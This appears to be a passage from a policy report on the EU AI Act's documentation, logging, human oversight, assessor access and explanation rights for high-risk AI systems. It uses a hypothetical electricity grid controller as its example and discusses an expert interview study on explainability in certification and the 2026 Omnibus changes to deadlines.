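Annex IV is the most demanding of these. The provider has to describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and the reasons for them, what it optimises, where the training data came from, and how people labelled and cleaned it. The provider also has to include signed and dated test reports. For the grid controller, an assessor should be able to learn whether the network minimises the number of homes it cuts off or the length of the cuts, and how it treats hospitals. The documentation doesn't have to contain the network's weights.

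Article 12 is much looser. The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and the recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The grid controller's provider could therefore argue that logging meter readings and disconnection orders is enough, without the scores that ranked the districts. Such a log would reach level 2 on IEEE 7001's scale for investigators. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so an engineer comparing a failure in January with one from the winter before might find that the older log no longer existed.

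Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't require a readable model or an explanation tool.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, spot anomalies, override its output and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, given how the clinicians in the Michigan experiment behaved. A grid can also fail within seconds, which is too fast for anyone to review each decision, so people would mostly oversee the controller by setting its limits beforehand and checking its logs afterwards.

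### Who may look at what, and when

Two kinds of outsider may examine a high-risk system. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a government has authorised to assess products before sale. A market surveillance authority is a public body that polices products already on the market. The consolidated texts on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page and the European Commission's *Article 74* page give them similar but not identical access:

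| | Notified body (Annex VII) | Market surveillance authority (Article 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and data | The technical documentation and, where relevant, full access to the training, validation and test data | Full access to the documentation and the same data, where relevant to its tasks |
| Tests | May demand more evidence or tests, and runs its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory | May test or audit using the provider's data and documents |
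| Internals | The trained model, including its relevant parameters | The source code |
| Conditions for internals | Access is necessary, and all other reasonable means are exhausted and have proved insufficient | Access is necessary, and other checks are exhausted or have proved insufficient |

The notified body and the authority must both give reasons when they request the system's internals. The notified body's request is also subject to trade-secret and intellectual-property law, while the authority must keep whatever it obtains confidential.

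The notified body's conditions are stricter because they are joined by "and" rather than "or". An authority can skip the remaining tests if it shows early on that testing won't answer its question. But Article 74, like IEEE 7001, mentions source code and not weights. The authority might get the weights through the EU's general law on product checks, which allows access to embedded software, but the Act would be clearer if it mentioned weights.

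Providers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III assess their own systems without a notified body. The grid controller is one of these systems, so no outsider has to read even its documentation before it goes into service. Biometric systems are the main exception. According to the German technical association VDE, their providers need a notified body if the relevant European standards are not available. Products such as medical devices follow their own assessment procedures, but the Annex VII rules on data, tests and trained models apply there too.

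Companies that build on someone else's AI system also need access to it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened that access. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share the system's known limitations and failure modes and give the company targeted technical access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk use in advance.

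The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a broader power to order companies to explain their AI systems and give access to them. The Office can fine a company for an incomplete answer, which would have helped the regulators in the Cruise case. But its new role mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It excludes regulated products and critical infrastructure, so other authorities still oversee most of the systems that could kill someone.

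### Why internals come last, and what that costs

Trade secrets are one reason the Act puts documents and tests before source code. A trained model is a file, and anyone who copies it has most of the product. A notified body may also assess the provider's competitors. Security is another reason, because someone with the grid controller's weights could calculate which false meter readings would make it cut off a hospital.

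Leaving the weights until last is also practical, since few assessors employ people who can examine them and many questions don't require it. The study of Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed no internal access. The Act gives assessors broad access to data at the first step, which can be more useful than access to weights. If an assessor sees that the grid controller's training data contain no heatwave, they know to test the controller under heatwave conditions.

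A problem with testing first is that random tests can miss a rare fault without giving any sign that they are insufficient. The notified body then has clean results and little reason to ask for the model, although the model might have helped it find the fault. It could still argue that no practical number of tests would be enough, but the provider could dispute this because the Act doesn't define "insufficient".

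The notified body also has a commercial reason not to press for access. Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body "of their choice", so the body has to justify its request to a customer who could choose another body next time.

Annex VII also doesn't specify what an assessor with access to the trained model and its relevant parameters may do with them, such as whether the assessor may calculate gradients or train copies of the model further. A provider could offer a few hours with the files on a locked-down computer and claim to have complied.

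A planted-flaw test could help with the first of these problems. Annex VII lets a notified body require further tests, and its wording seems broad enough to include this one. The provider would train ten copies of the controller, each with a different fault chosen by someone outside the test team, and the team would run its usual tests on all ten. If the team caught only three of the faults, the notified body would have measured evidence that the tests were insufficient. Ten copies give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, with a 95% interval of 7% to 65%, but even 65% would be poor for a system that can cut off a hospital.

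With such a test, the order seems reasonable for systems with a few dozen inputs, like the stroke models, but it is harder to defend for a network that works from camera images.

### Fifteen experts on explanations as evidence

Providers could include the results of explainable AI (XAI) methods, such as heat maps and surrogate models, in their technical documentation. In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) asked 15 experts whether this would help.

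The researchers interviewed 15 people from their own networks between January and March 2024. All 15 came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland or lived there permanently. The researchers excluded two further interviews because the participants lacked expertise in one of the fields. Six of the 15 had the top rating for knowledge of certification and five were active researchers on explanation methods, but only one had the top rating in both.

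Some of these experts had already used explanation methods during development to find errors in existing models, check whether a model's reasoning was plausible, and understand their data better. The methods also helped AI developers talk to specialists in the field where the system would be used. Researchers found the asthma rule in much the same way.

Even in development, most companies did not routinely use explanation methods. The experts said the expense was hard to justify, especially when an outside client was paying for the project. Developers often chose SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs, because it is free and easy to use, although the experts doubted its reliability. Projects failed when the intended users couldn't understand the explanations or had no time for them, or when nobody knew enough to check a pattern the method had found. Some methods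 also gave different results when run again.

The experts fell into two main groups on the role of explanations in certification. One group expected them to have little influence, either because certifiers would rely on other measures, such as minimum performance figures, or because explanations of complex systems could never be complete and robust enough. The other group, which included many who had used explanation methods successfully, thought certification should include anything that finds defects early. But they saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property) and human inspectors.

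Almost all of them agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. This is a serious problem for certification, which normally compares a product with a stated requirement. Several wanted specific metrics, so that companies would know what the AI Act requires. Two argued that explainability is more a question for society than for the engineers on standards committees.

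Two of the experts, P2 and P6, pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but have no process for checking whether it is correct. That works fairly well when the evidence is a record of what engineers did, but an explanation method can produce false evidence without anyone intending it, as some of the heat maps did. Fresz and colleagues ask who should be responsible in that case. Manufacturers probably can't guarantee an explanation with current methods, and certifiers would need much more expertise in AI to examine how a manufacturer produced it.

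Another expert, P5, explained that ordinary software is easier to certify because testers can assume that one test case represents a group of similar cases, and that a competent programmer doesn't write code that fails at random. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network, which can give different results for two pictures of the same junction that look alike to a tester.

The study collected opinions and didn't test any explanations. Fresz and colleagues doubt that more interviews would have changed the result, but they drew their sample from three neighbouring countries and their own contacts, so experts elsewhere might disagree. The interviews also took place before most of the planted-flaw experiments described earlier. Those experiments give some support to the group that wanted explanations included, because a certifier could test a manufacturer's explanation method in the same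 way and weigh its results accordingly.

### Aircraft, cars and machines

The four duties don't apply directly to a car's braking controller, even though it is safety-critical. Annex I divides the EU's product laws into two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, the Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft and motor vehicles, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the requirements have to be set through each sector's own law.

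This is because these sectors already had authorities and approval procedures before the Act. The European Union explains in the Omnibus that it wants aviation rules to reflect the Act's requirements without interfering with the sector's existing governance, assessment and enforcement. A second approval system could also give a manufacturer conflicting instructions about the same part. EASA's proposed rules, described earlier, would bring the Act's requirements into aviation.

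Aviation and vehicle rules are only weakly tied to the Act. When the Commission writes new rules on AI safety components in these sectors, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". These include documentation, logs, information and oversight, but not the access rules in Article 74 and Annex VII, so a car or aircraft certifier can see only what the sector's own law allows. The Omnibus sets no deadline for the new rules, and the sectors are expected to adopt the requirements "in due course".

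The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so an industrial robot no longer has to satisfy two laws at once. In return, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law by 2 August 2028. These must cover the four duties as well as log-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Car and aircraft makers have no equivalent list or date.

### A right to an explanation, except for infrastructure

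The Act also gives people outside the company and the authorities a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of an Annex III system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

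The right covers the decision more than the model. A bank might have to tell a customer that a credit score led to a refusal and that missed payments were the main factor, but it wouldn't have to describe the model. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for the Austrian government, that Article 86 doesn't specify in detail what to provide. The research programme AlgoSoc adds that the right matters only where the EU's data protection law doesn't already give people one.

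Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, lists the excluded systems as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 86 doesn't give a reason, but several are plausible. These systems mostly control equipment rather than make decisions about individuals, so there is often no personal decision to explain. A detailed account of how the grid controller chooses districts could also help an attacker. And if a system fails and thousands of people lose power, an investigator can learn far more from the logs than those people could from individual letters of explanation.

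These reasons don't cover every case. Suppose the grid controller cuts off the same poor district in four emergencies out of five, and one resident depends on a ventilator at home. Choosing that district puts the resident's health at risk, so they have good reason to ask why it was chosen, but Article 86 gives them no right to an explanation. They could complain to the market surveillance authority, which could examine the documents and data. A published rule for choosing districts might serve residents better than individual explanations, and would reveal much less to an attacker than the model itself would.

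The exclusion may cover fewer systems than it seems. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that draft EU guidelines treat infrastructure software as high-risk only if it has a direct protective function and isn't used solely for cybersecurity. But people affected by software outside the high-risk category still have no right to an explanation under Article 86, and the four duties don't apply to that software either.

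### The dates and standards in late 2026

The changes proposed in November 2025 became law, with amendments. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, but the final text has fixed dates. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

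| | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| The four duties for Annex III systems, such as the grid controller | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for products in Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent duties for machinery | 2 August 2027, under the Act | By 2 August 2028, under the machinery law |
| The authorities' access powers (Article 74) and the right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

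The right to an explanation, in the last row, has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that it doesn't have to explain anything until then. Even a deployer willing to give an explanation may not have the necessary information, because the provider doesn't have to supply it yet.

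The duties for medical devices and other Section A products may also shrink before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those cases. The Omnibus also lets companies with fewer than 750 employees, subject to financial limits, submit the Annex IV documentation in a simplified form that notified bodies must accept. This saves those companies work, but reviewers who start with documents need them to be detailed.

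Late harmonised standards were a main reason for the delay. These are European technical standards written to match an EU law. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's official journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Without one, every provider has to work out what "sufficiently transparent" means and defend its answer. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers advice for use until the standards are approved.

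The European standards bodies planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single draft standard, prEN 18229-1. The separate draft on logging has completed its public enquiry, but the committee still has to deal with the comments, and the standards bodies have to approve and publish the text before the Commission can cite it. According to VDE, prEN 18285, a draft on how to carry out conformity assessments, is also unfinished. The experts' doubts about measuring explainability suggest that logging will be the easiest of the three subjects to standardise.

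The Act doesn't cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date that applies to it, unless the design later changes significantly. The European Union specifies that one unit is enough, so a provider that lawfully sells a single grid controller before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new logging or documentation requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.
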